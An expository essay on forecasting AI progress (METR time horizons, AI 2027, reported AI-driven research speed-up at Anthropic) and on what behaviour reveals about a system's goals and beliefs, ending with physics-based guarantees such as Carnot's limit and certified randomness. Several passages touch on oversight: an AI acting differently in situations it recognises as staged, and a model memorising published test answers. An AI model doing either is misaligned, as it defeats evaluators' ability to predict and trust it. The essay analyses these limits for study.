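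In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how long METR's 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times in five, would be by the end of the year. It was then 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

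The median expert also expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours by 2030. Starting from 1.5 hours, a doubling every seven months would reach eight hours in September 2027, so the experts expected progress to slow below even METR's long-run trend. They may have had good reasons, but the first results went against them. A METR researcher who had stayed closer to the trend also underestimated progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she writes that the long-run trend implied a 50% horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and that her forecasts from the month before already felt "much too conservative".

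Other forecasters have overestimated the pace of AI progress. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within about two years. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable quantities moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, reached 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. The scenario's figure for OpenAI's yearly revenue, $18 billion, was slightly below the actual figure of about $20 billion.

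The grading shows why a forecaster should write down exactly what would count as success. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the predicted pace when measured against one of the group's curves and 0.66 times against another, because the graph the group originally shared contained an error. Giving each prediction equal weight also changes the overall figure, from about 65% to 75%, but 7 of the 15 predictions were about compute.

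Confident predictions by individuals did worse. *2025 in AI predictions* judges Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 mostly false. It also marks as false another person's forecast of a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of mathematics' million-dollar prize problems that year. But events with a 60% chance should fail to happen two times in five, so only a long list of such forecasts can show whether someone's probabilities are too high.

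Forecasts for distant dates can't yet be checked against results. The institute's experts forecast that AI will outperform top professionals at nearly all non-physical work in 2050, if it does so this century. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher test scores, so results on today's tests are some evidence about such forecasts. But someone who thinks the tests measure the wrong thing can expect high scores soon and human-level AI much later.

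These longer forecasts can also change quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that one of the group's forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. He was forecasting when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

### When a trend breaks

The case for extending trends is that they often hold even when the forecaster can't explain them. Farmer and Lafond used no facts about how their 53 technologies worked. A steady fall in cost may come from many separate improvements, and a forecaster doesn't have to foresee any of them if engineers keep finding new ones. Experts who know the details can do worse. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

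The main objection is that past measurements don't show when a trend will end. Suppose one quantity doubles every year, while another starts out growing at nearly the same rate but levels off at 1,000 times its initial value. After five years the two differ by only 3%, far less than the uncertainty in a time horizon, so the early measurements fit both. After ten years the first is about twice the second, and after fifteen it is more than thirty times as large.

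Farmer and Lafond reply that trends in their data did sometimes break, and that the forecast errors they measured include the effects of those breaks. A forecaster can therefore make the range wide enough to allow for a break without knowing when one will come. This treats the trend as one member of a reference class. The method works for solar panels if they are like the other 52 technologies in the test, but it is less clear that the abilities of AI models are like those technologies. A cost in dollars also has a more stable meaning than a time horizon, which changes with the choice of tasks.

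Knowing something about the mechanism behind a trend can suggest when the trend will break. *METR Time Horizons* argues that the recent fast growth came partly from *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. While reinforcement learning uses a small share of a company's compute, the company can increase that amount much faster than its total compute. In an invented example, reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the total and its share grows two and a half times a year. After five years it uses nearly all the compute and can then grow only about as fast as the total. The post expected a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027.

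Evidence from one company has so far pointed the other way. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 examining internal data. METR concluded that by October the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though with great uncertainty. The argument about reinforcement learning may still be right about that one source of growth, but a forecaster can understand one part of a mechanism correctly and miss another that matters more, as did the doctors who reasoned that suppressing extra heartbeats would save lives.

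Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected the speed-up to be substantial. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) But outsiders can't check the finding properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR thought most useful. METR warns that its measure covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration.

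METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months. It has little confidence in that conclusion because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation.

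## Inferring beliefs and goals from behaviour

Someone playing chess against a computer also has to predict its moves, but can't do so by extending a trend, because the position may never have come up before. A sensible player works out the computer's best move and expects it to make that one. In *Intentional Systems*, Daniel Dennett (1971) compared this method with two other ways of predicting what a system will do.

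People who take the *physical stance* predict what a system will do from its physical condition and the laws of nature. They can predict that a computer full of flood water won't work, but nobody could follow every current in the machine through a game of chess. People who take the *design stance* assume that each part will do its job. A typist who expects a bell near the end of the line is taking this stance. Someone who knew the computer's chess program could work out its next move by following the program's instructions, but Dennett wrote that the best programs were already too complex for even their designers to do this.

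A chess player who takes the *intentional stance* towards a computer opponent treats it as rational. The player ascribes goals to it, such as checkmate, and information, such as where the pieces are, then works out the most reasonable move and predicts that the computer will make it. The player does not need to know how the program works, so this method suits a black box well, but the player must assume that the system is well designed for its goals.

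Dennett called such predictions "very precarious". They can fail if the program has a flaw, if several moves are equally good, or if the program finds better moves than the person predicting it can. In the last case a weak player will often be wrong about the next move, but can still be fairly sure who will win.

Natural selection supports the assumption that animals are well designed. Dennett's example is a mouse that can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another. Anyone can predict that it will go towards the cheese without having studied mice in mazes. When such a prediction fails, people usually revise the information or goals they ascribed to the system before they question its rationality. If a friend ignores a shout of "Fire!", for example, we suppose that he didn't hear it. This flexibility also makes the method hard to refute.

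Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He therefore thought that doubts about whether a computer really has beliefs were misplaced. The calculation is the same whether one calls the ascribed states beliefs or "Intentional whatnots". Realists such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor hold that a belief is a particular state inside the believer that helps to cause behaviour. On that view, a system could act just as if it believed something without believing it.

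A chess player who only wants to predict an opponent's next move can ignore the dispute over whether attributed beliefs and goals are internal states or only useful descriptions. The dispute matters more when someone expects a pattern of behaviour to continue in untested conditions. An internal state that causes the pattern is a stronger reason to expect this than a description that has only been useful so far.

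### Goals and mistakes

If a mouse runs toward cheese and away from a cat, either wanting the cheese or wanting to avoid the cat would explain its choice. An experimenter can separate the two goals by removing the cat or by putting the cheese beside the cat. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that observers can resolve this kind of ambiguity if the agent is perfectly rational and they watch it in enough different environments.

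Some ambiguities remain even then. Researchers often describe a goal by a *reward function*, which gives a number to each step an agent takes, and assume that the agent tries to make the total as large as possible. Doubling every reward does not change which behaviour is best. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a much larger family of changes that also leave the best behaviour as it was. Give every state $s$ any number $\Phi(s)$, and to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$ add

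$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later step. When we add up these extra rewards along a route, everything cancels except the numbers for the first and last states:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the agent discounts future rewards and never stops acting, the term for the last state shrinks to zero. The total reward for every route from the same start then changes by the same amount, so the best route stays the best.

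For example, suppose one mouse gets 10 points for reaching the cheese, with no discounting. A second mouse gets the same 10 points, but also gains 4 whenever it enters a certain corridor and loses 4 whenever it leaves. On any route from a nest outside the corridor to cheese outside the corridor, the extra points cancel, so both mice have the same best routes. Rearranging the maze doesn't change this. An observer can't tell which mouse is which, but rarely needs to, because the mice have no reason to act differently.

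The ambiguity becomes serious if the agent might make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann treat behaviour as the joint product of a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into actions and includes all the agent's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. A woman who wins nearly all her chess games may want to win and choose the best moves for that goal. She may instead want to lose and always choose the worst moves for that goal, which are the same moves. Or she may want nothing and move that way by habit. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

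Choosing the simplest explanation, as people do when they continue 1, 2, 4, 8 with 16, would probably not lead to the one a friend would give, that she wants to win but gets careless when tired. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. With a small addition that runs the planner, any such program also produces the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. The explanation by habit is nearly that short, because it consists of the behaviour and an instruction to ignore rewards. The explanation that she wants to lose is only about two minus signs longer than the one that she wants to win. Armstrong and Mindermann expect the friend's explanation to be longer than the explanation by habit, because it also has to specify which of her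 moves are mistakes.

They call these results only semi-formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could devise a language that makes the friend's explanation the shortest, but would have to know beforehand which explanation to favour.

Natural selection does not settle what an animal wants either. A mouse that wanted to be eaten, but always chose the actions least likely to bring that about, would behave like an ordinary mouse and survive as well. The difference doesn't matter for predicting an agent, but it does for helping one. Armstrong and Mindermann were concerned with AI systems that learn people's goals by watching them. Such a system might start suggesting blunders if it concluded that the chess player wanted to lose.

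In practice people mostly agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that these assumptions do not come from observation alone. AI researchers often make the simple assumption that people choose better options more often but make random errors. This assumption fails when the errors are systematic. Under it, a man who puts off calling the dentist every day for a month will seem not to want his tooth fixed. Watching an agent for longer would not help, but evidence from inside it might.

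### A known goal and unknown beliefs

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how far an observer can predict an AI system's decisions in a new environment if the observer knows the system's goal and is sure that the system pursues it well.

They make two main assumptions. The first is optimality, which means that the AI has an internal model of what causes what and makes the decision that this model predicts will give the best average result. The second is competence, which they call *grounding* and which means that, in the familiar environment, the AI's model gives the correct probabilities for the results of every decision. The observer also knows these probabilities but cannot see the rest of the model.

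Their example is an AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, to help as many patients as possible. There are five equally common types of patient, which nobody can tell apart. Doctors then consider using the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone healthy blood pressure. The table shows who recovers, with the result for A first. The last two columns come from two models the AI might have.

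| Type of patient | Healthy blood pressure without the second drug | Recovers without the second drug (A / B) | Recovers with it, by model 1 (A / B) | Recovers with it, by model 2 (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | no | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | no | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | yes | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | no | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
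| Share who recover | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

The two models agree about all patients who do not take the second drug, so an AI with either model prescribes B to them. When patients do take the second drug, an AI with model 1 still prescribes B, but one with model 2 switches to A. Doctors who only watch the AI treat patients who do not take the second drug cannot find out what it would prescribe to patients who do, however long they watch.

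The observations still provide some information. Patients of types 1 and 4 already had healthy blood pressure, so setting it to healthy changes nothing for them. Among those two types, B cures one more type than A does, which puts it ahead by 20 percentage points across all patients. The observer doesn't know how the other 60% would respond. At one extreme, they would all recover on A and none on B, and at the other, the reverse. B's lead is therefore between 20 − 60 = −40 and 20 + 60 = 80 percentage points. Since this range includes zero, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

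Bellot and colleagues call an AI *weakly predictable* in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. If there were three treatments, ruling out one would make the AI only weakly predictable, but that could be enough for safety if the treatment ruled out was the dangerous one.

Their first theorem gives the exact condition. Suppose that an intervention sets a variable to the value $z$, and that the AI knows the facts $c$ about the case. The observer needs three numbers from the familiar environment for each decision $d$. Let $p_d$ be the share of cases in which those facts hold and the variable has the value $z$ anyway, let $m_d$ be the average result in those cases, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $q_d$ be the share of all cases in which the variable has some other value. The observer can rule out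 decision $d^*$ if and only if some other decision $d$ satisfies

$$\frac{m_d\,p_d}{p_d+q_d} \;>\; \frac{m_{d^*}\,p_{d^*}+q_{d^*}}{p_{d^*}+q_{d^*}}$$

The left side is the worst average result that the AI could expect from $d$, and the right side is the best that it could expect from $d^*$. The observer can rule out $d^*$ if its best case is worse than the worst case of an alternative $d$. The share $q$ of cases matters because anything might happen in them once the intervention changes the variable. In the medical example, the AI knows nothing about individual patients, so both denominators equal 1. The left side is 0.4 for B and the right side is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 for A, so the difference is −0.4, the same −40 points as before.

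If more patients already had healthy blood pressure, the record could be enough. Suppose 90 patients in 100 did, and B cured 20 more of them than A. The other ten could change B's lead by at most ten either way, so B would lead by between 10 and 30 patients, and the observer could rule out A.

Weaker assumptions widen the range. If the AI's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 on a standard measure, the worst case for B's lead falls from −0.40 to about −0.55. The AI may also pursue a stand-in for recovery. If at least 90% of patients who recover also count as successes by the stand-in, Bellot and colleagues can guarantee only that the lead is no worse than −0.64. If the stand-in might have nothing to do with recovery, the limit is −1, which rules nothing out. The observer also can't rule anything out if the AI has been told that something about blood pressure will change, but not what.

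These limits are worst cases, since they allow every model that fits the probabilities, including ones that a pharmacologist would reject because no drug acts that way. Bellot and colleagues show that knowing more about the causes narrows the range. A developer could also describe some patients on the second drug to the AI and see what it prescribes. The limits matter most for situations that nobody can stage in advance, or that the AI would recognise as staged.

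### Recovering a model from a policy

The same three researchers and David Abel proved another theorem that seems to point the other way. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a *world model*, a representation of how the environment works that can be used to predict the results of actions. Anyone who knows the agent's *policy*, meaning what it would do for each goal in each situation, can recover this model.

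The method is to give the agent goals that offer a choice. For example, a robot might face a sticky door that opens on only some pushes. We tell the robot to push the door 100 times and make sure that the door opens either at most 20 times or more than 20 times. Before it starts, it must turn left if it is aiming for the first option and right if it is aiming for the second. A competent robot will choose the likelier option, so we can learn which one that is from the way it turns. We then repeat the test with 21, 22 and so on in place of 20. If the robot switches sides at about 30, the door opens on about 30% of pushes. A less competent robot may choose wrongly when the two options are almost equally likely, so we can still find the switching point, but less precisely.

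Richens and colleagues measure competence by two numbers. The agent must handle goals with up to $n$ steps, and its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. If an action really leads to a certain result with probability $P$, the error in the recovered probability is then at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For the sticky door, with $P = 0.3$ and goals of 101 steps, the error is at most 6.5 percentage points for a perfect agent and 9.2 for an agent guaranteed only half the best possible success rate. Lengthening the goals to 10,001 steps cuts both figures to a tenth. The limit is less informative for rare events. If the door opened on one push in 1,000, the limit for a perfect agent with 101-step goals would be about 0.45 points, more than four times the true probability, so an agent could be that competent without having learned how rare the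 event was.

The theorem does not cover agents that care only about the next step. These agents need to know which action is more likely to work, but not how likely, and Richens and colleagues prove that one cannot infer useful bounds on the probabilities from their policies. The theorem also assumes that the environment has finitely many states, follows fixed probabilities and is fully visible to the agent. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of their environment.

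The two theorems are compatible because they are about different facts. Richens and colleagues recover what the agent's own actions do in the environment where it is competent. For the medical AI, this means the probabilities of each result under A and under B, without the second drug. Models 1 and 2 give the same probabilities for these results, but different predictions about what would happen if someone else changed the patients' blood pressure. No goal that the AI can pursue with A and B alone depends on what would happen in that case. If the AI could prescribe the second drug itself, and was good at achieving goals that involved doing so, the observer could learn from its policy what the drug does and tell the models apart.

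The theorem about general agents supports the one about prediction. Bellot and colleagues have to assume that the AI's model is correct in familiar conditions. Richens and colleagues give a reason to believe this assumption is roughly true if the AI has shown that it can achieve many long goals in those conditions.

Both theorems also show how much of Dennett's method depends on what the observer already knows. He pointed out that ascribing beliefs and desires is circular, because what we can infer about an agent's desires from an action depends on its beliefs, and vice versa. Richens and colleagues know the agent's goals and competence, so they can work out its model. An observer who knew the model and the competence could try to work out the goals. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows the environment and all of the behaviour but not the competence, and can't determine the goals at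 all.

### A machine that looks up its answers

Richens and colleagues prove their theorem for any sufficiently competent agent, however it works inside. The theorem would apply even to a machine that looked up each action in an enormous table. Someone could calculate a world model from the table's entries, although the machine itself never does this calculation.

Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), used such a table to argue that behaviour does not establish intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason at all. He started from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The number of conversations that people could type in an hour is finite. Block imagined a huge team of programmers who list all of those in which one side's replies are sensible, perhaps by writing what Block's Aunt Bertha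 would say. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line.

This machine would respond sensibly to anything a judge could type in an hour, but Block thought that it had "the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the wit in its replies would belong to the programmers. His argument goes further than Moore's theorem that finite experiments on an unknown machine leave some of its behaviour untested. Block argued that even if we knew every reply the machine would ever give, we still wouldn't know whether it thinks.

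Block considered the objection that he had changed the meaning of "intelligent". He answered with the example of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both. Jones is copying each grandmaster's moves against the other, and people who discover this stop taking his play as a sign of intelligence. Block also denied that he was favouring the human way of thinking. His argument excludes only certain kinds of process, so Martians who processed information quite differently from people could still be intelligent.

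Some philosophers, including Dennett, don't share Block's intuition. They think being intelligent is like being fluent in Italian, which nobody could fake through an hour of perfect conversation. By Dennett's definition, the machine is an intentional system, because the best way to predict its replies is to ask what Aunt Bertha believes and wants.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepted that Block's machine is logically possible but argued that it could not exist. English text carries about one bit of information per character, so each further character roughly doubles the number of things the judge might have typed. After $n$ characters there are about $2^n$ possibilities, and the table needs at least one bit for each. Shieber estimated that the part of the universe that could affect us can store fewer than $10^{200}$ bits. The longest input that a table could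 handle therefore satisfies

$$2^n \le 10^{200} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \le 200\,\log_2 10 \approx 664$$

Shieber rounds this to 670 characters, or about 140 words, which take less than a minute to say.

A smaller table might pass if it happened to contain the conversations the judge chose. Shieber addresses this by sampling conversations at random. If a machine can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, its chance of handling at least three quarters of $k$ random ones is below $e^{-k/16}$. That is about one in 500 for 100 conversations and one in $10^{27}$ for 1,000. Covering only half of the possible conversations doesn't help the table's builders much either, because halving the storage only lets them handle conversations one character longer.

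The argument does not depend much on the exact numbers. The 670 characters cover only the judge's side, so if the replies are as long as the questions, the conversation takes under two minutes instead of under one. If the estimate of the universe's storage were too low by a factor of $10^{1000}$, the judge would need about 4,000 characters, which is still less than five minutes of talk. Block had suggested that matter in some part of the universe might be infinitely divisible, so that the whole table could fit into a space the size of a head. Shieber replies that modern physics limits the information in any region whether or not matter is divisible.

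Shieber seems to be right that no real machine could pass a long, unrestricted test by looking up whole conversations. He infers this from behaviour together with a limit on the machine's size, much as a conformance tester needs a limit on the number of states. Block could accept this and still hold his main claim, because the limit comes from physics, not behaviour. According to Shieber, Block considered redefining intelligence to exclude machines that need exponentially more resources for longer conversations, but said this would concede his point, since it adds a condition about what happens inside the machine.

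Shieber's limit doesn't rule out a very small box that passes by using a hidden radio link to the real Aunt Bertha, so the judge has to make sure that the machine is sealed off. The table's builders could also save space by using a single entry for a thousand greetings that call for the same reply. If they kept replacing entries with rules, they would end up with a compact program that works out its answers. It is hard to say at what point the machine would stop being as unintelligent as a toaster, and Shieber doesn't claim to settle this. He argues only that Block's objection fails, and allows that a different one might succeed.

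The sampling argument also depends on the judge choosing questions that the builders could not have planned for. Someone who only reads a transcript doesn't know whether the judge did so, which is why Shieber compares transcripts to rigged demonstrations. He later called the possibility of memorised answers the best argument against behavioural tests (*In support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, 2015).

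For a machine of known size, a much shorter test is enough to rule out a complete table. One terabyte holds about 8 trillion bits, so a complete table could cover only the first 43 characters of what a judge might type. A language model that fits into a few terabytes and keeps up an unrehearsed conversation is therefore not looking up its replies in a complete table. It may still have memorised the answers to a published test, because those would fit easily.

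## Conclusions that hold whatever is inside

Shieber ruled out a complete lookup table by combining a conversation with a physical limit on storage. Sometimes a physical limit is enough without testing the system.

### The best possible engine

Suppose an inventor claims that a sealed engine turns 70% of the heat it draws from steam at 800 K (527°C) into work and releases the rest into air at 300 K (27°C). We can reject the claim without testing the engine, using an argument that goes back to the French engineer Sadi Carnot in 1824.

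Carnot imagined a *reversible* engine, which can run backwards and use the same amount of work to move the same heat from the cold side to the hot side. Suppose a reversible engine between these temperatures turns 62.5% of the heat into work. The inventor's engine takes 100 joules from the steam, delivers 70 joules of work and releases 30 joules into the air. We use 62.5 joules of that work to drive the reversible engine backwards, so that it takes 37.5 joules from the air and returns 100 joules to the steam. The steam has regained the heat it lost, the air has lost 7.5 joules overall, and 7.5 joules of work are left over.

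Together the two engines have turned heat from the air entirely into work and changed nothing else. The second law of thermodynamics forbids this. If it were possible, a ship could cross the ocean without fuel by cooling the seawater.

The same argument shows that all reversible engines between the same two temperatures are equally efficient, because otherwise a better one could drive a worse one backwards. We therefore need to calculate the efficiency of only one, and the easiest is a cylinder of ideal gas. The gas expands at the hot temperature $T_h$ to $r$ times its volume and takes in heat $Q_h$. We insulate it and let it expand further until it cools to $T_c$. Then we compress it at $T_c$ by the same factor $r$, while it gives off heat $Q_c$, and finally we insulate it and compress it back to its starting point. For $N$ molecules,

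$$Q_h = NkT_h \ln r, \qquad Q_c = NkT_c \ln r$$

where $k$ is a constant of nature. The work is the difference between the two, so the efficiency is

$$\frac{Q_h - Q_c}{Q_h} = 1 - \frac{T_c}{T_h} = 1 - \frac{300}{800} = 62.5\%$$

This argument relies on the second law instead of knowledge of the mechanism. The law also rests on experience, so Hume's doubt applies to it, but that experience includes every engine anyone has built. The argument is more likely to fail because the box isn't the kind of engine it covers than because the law is false. Carnot's limit applies to engines that work in repeated cycles and get all their energy from the heat, so a box with a hidden battery could deliver 70% until the battery ran down. A buyer also can't use the limit to judge whether the engine is any good, since an engine with an efficiency of 5% satisfies it too.

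Carnot thought heat was a fluid that passed through an engine without being used up. Around 1850, Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) rebuilt his argument on the second law and kept his conclusion that no engine can be more efficient than a reversible one working between the same two temperatures.

### Collisions that have already happened

Before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started near Geneva in 2008, some people feared that its collisions would create tiny black holes that would swallow the Earth. Nobody could run a trial to find out. But cosmic rays, fast particles from space, had been hitting the Earth for billions of years. When a proton of energy $E$ hits another proton at rest, the energy available for making new particles is about

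$$\sqrt{2E\,mc^2}$$

where $mc^2$ is the energy of a proton at rest, 0.94 billion electronvolts. The LHC's design called for 14 trillion electronvolts per collision, which a cosmic ray matches if $E$ is about $10^{17}$ electronvolts. A safety review at CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, estimated in 2008 that cosmic rays had already carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on Earth.

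The argument from cosmic rays doesn't depend on any theory of what their collisions with the Earth produce. If they produced something that destroys planets, the Earth would be gone. But the argument has a gap, because the LHC's two beams meet head-on, and some of the products could move slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them. When a cosmic ray hits a particle at rest, the products fly on at nearly the speed of light. The Earth would still stop an electrically charged black hole moving that fast, but a neutral one might pass through and do no harm.

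Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, closed this gap by considering dense stars. A white dwarf has roughly the mass of the Sun in a ball the size of the Earth, and a neutron star is far denser still. Cosmic rays hit these stars too, and the stars would stop any black holes produced, even neutral ones. Giddings and Mangano calculated how fast a trapped black hole would grow under various theories of gravity. Under some theories, it would have no noticeable effect on the Earth before the Sun died, and under the others, such black holes would already have destroyed white dwarfs or neutron stars that astronomers can see and know to be very old.

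The survival of the stars is also better evidence than the survival of the Earth. People would find themselves on a surviving planet even if most planets had been destroyed, but they could have looked up and found no old white dwarfs.

This version relies on more theory than the simple one. It requires calculating whether a star would stop the black hole and how quickly the star would then disappear, and both depend on how black holes take in matter.

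### The chance that the argument is wrong

Mangano once spoke of a probability below $10^{-40}$ for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which objects that such a number is much smaller than the chance that the estimate itself is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, developed this objection formally. An expert who calculates a probability really gives the probability of the disaster *if the argument is sound*. Let $X$ be the disaster and $A$ the event that the argument is sound. Then

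$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the theory, the model or the arithmetic contains a serious mistake, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is one in a million. The first term is about $10^{-40}$, and the second is $10^{-3} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-9}$. Even if Mangano's figure were too low by a factor of $10^{30}$, correcting it would raise the total by only a tenth.

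With 8 billion people at risk, a chance of one in a billion comes to an average of eight deaths. This result depends heavily on the figure of one in a million, which I invented, like the one in 1,000. If the one in a million were instead one in 100, the average would be 80,000 deaths. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the right figure depends on the other reasons to think the collider is safe.

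A second argument helps if it would still hold were the first wrong. Stephen Hawking predicted that tiny black holes would evaporate almost at once. Giddings and Mangano assumed they would not, so a mistake in Hawking's theory would not affect their conclusion. If each argument had one chance in 1,000 of being flawed, and the flaws were independent, the chance of both being flawed would be one in a million, and the total would fall to $10^{-12}$. But physicists trained in the same theories may make the same mistakes, as the programmers of Knight and Leveson's 27 versions did.

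### Random numbers from an untrusted box

Physical law can also establish facts about a device whose maker might be dishonest. Suppose someone buys a box that prints random numbers for secret codes. The maker could have filled it with a long list of numbers and kept a copy. If the maker produced the list by tossing coins, the list would pass any statistical test of randomness, even though the maker would know every number.

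A pair of boxes can do better. Each has a switch with two positions and shows either +1 or −1. In every round, the experimenters set the two switches at random, far enough apart that neither box can learn the other's setting in time, and multiply the two results. Let $E_{ij}$ be the average product when the first switch is in position $i$ and the second in position $j$. The CHSH score, named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt, is

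$$S = E_{11} + E_{12} + E_{21} - E_{22}$$

Now suppose that the boxes work from lists. Before each round, the first box has an answer ready for each switch position, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the second has $b_1$ and $b_2$. For that round the sum is

$$a_1b_1 + a_1b_2 + a_2b_1 - a_2b_2 = a_1(b_1+b_2) + a_2(b_1-b_2)$$

Since $b_1$ and $b_2$ are either equal or opposite, one bracket is zero and the other is 2 or −2. The sum is therefore always 2 or −2, so its average can't exceed 2, whatever mechanism stores the lists.

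Quantum theory predicts that measurements on two *entangled* particles, whose results are linked in a way that separate lists cannot reproduce, can exceed this limit. With the best settings, the first three averages are $1/\sqrt{2}$ and the fourth is $-1/\sqrt{2}$, so the score is $4/\sqrt{2} = 2\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.83, which is the most that quantum theory allows. If the boxes reliably score above 2, some of the answers did not exist before the switches were set, so nobody can have kept a copy of them. *Randomness in Quantum Mechanics* (2016) states that generating these numbers doesn't depend on how the devices work.

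Stefano Pironio and colleagues reported the first experiment of this kind in 2010, in *Random Numbers Certified by Bell's Theorem*. They used two entangled atoms about a metre apart and scored 2.41 over 3,016 rounds. That is halfway between 2 and 2.83, so if quantum theory is right, a true score of 2.41 would mean at most about half the rounds could have come from lists. The score could be partly luck with so few rounds. After allowing for this, they certified 42 new random bits with 99% confidence.

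Pironio and colleagues' atoms were only a metre apart, too close to rule out a signal between them, so the team had to assume that there was none. Later experiments measured particles of light so far apart that a signal between them would have had to travel faster than light. *Experimentally Generated Random Numbers Certified by the Impossibility of Superluminal Signaling* (2017) reported 256 random bits. *Experimentally Generated Randomness Certified by the Impossibility of Superluminal Signals* (2018) reported 1,024, which no test could tell apart from ideal coin tosses with an advantage of more than about one in a trillion. In 2025 the American standards institute NIST and the University of Colorado Boulder opened a public service that publishes random numbers made this way.

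The 2018 result requires that nothing can signal faster than light and that the experimenters choose the switch settings independently of the boxes. It doesn't require quantum theory to be true. If the maker could predict the settings, the boxes could carry lists prepared for those settings and reach any score up to 4. Using random choices to make random numbers isn't circular, because the choices only have to be unpredictable to the boxes and can be public afterwards, while the output stays secret. The certificate covers only the moment when the numbers appear, since a transmitter that sends them to the maker a second later would leave the score unchanged.

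### Checking each answer

For some tasks, checking an answer is easier than producing it, so a user can check each answer instead of relying on the box's track record. One example is multiplying two tables of numbers, or *matrices*. The usual method takes a billion multiplications for two matrices with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns each, but the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check the result with far less computation.

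Suppose a box claims that

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}$$

We call these matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$. We toss a coin for each column to get a list $v$ of zeros and ones, then compare $A(Bv)$ with $Cv$. If $v = (0, 1)$, then $Bv = (6, 8)$ and $A(Bv) = (22, 50)$, but $Cv = (22, 51)$, so the box is wrong. If $v = (1, 0)$, both sides equal $(19, 43)$ and we miss the error. Two of the four possible lists, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$, reveal the error.

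A wrong answer of any size fails at least half the time. Let $D = AB - C$, and suppose $D$ has a nonzero entry $d$ in some column. If we toss the coin for that column last, the entry of $Dv$ for the row containing $d$ is either a number fixed by the earlier tosses or that number plus $d$. These can't both be zero, so at least one result of the last toss exposes the error.

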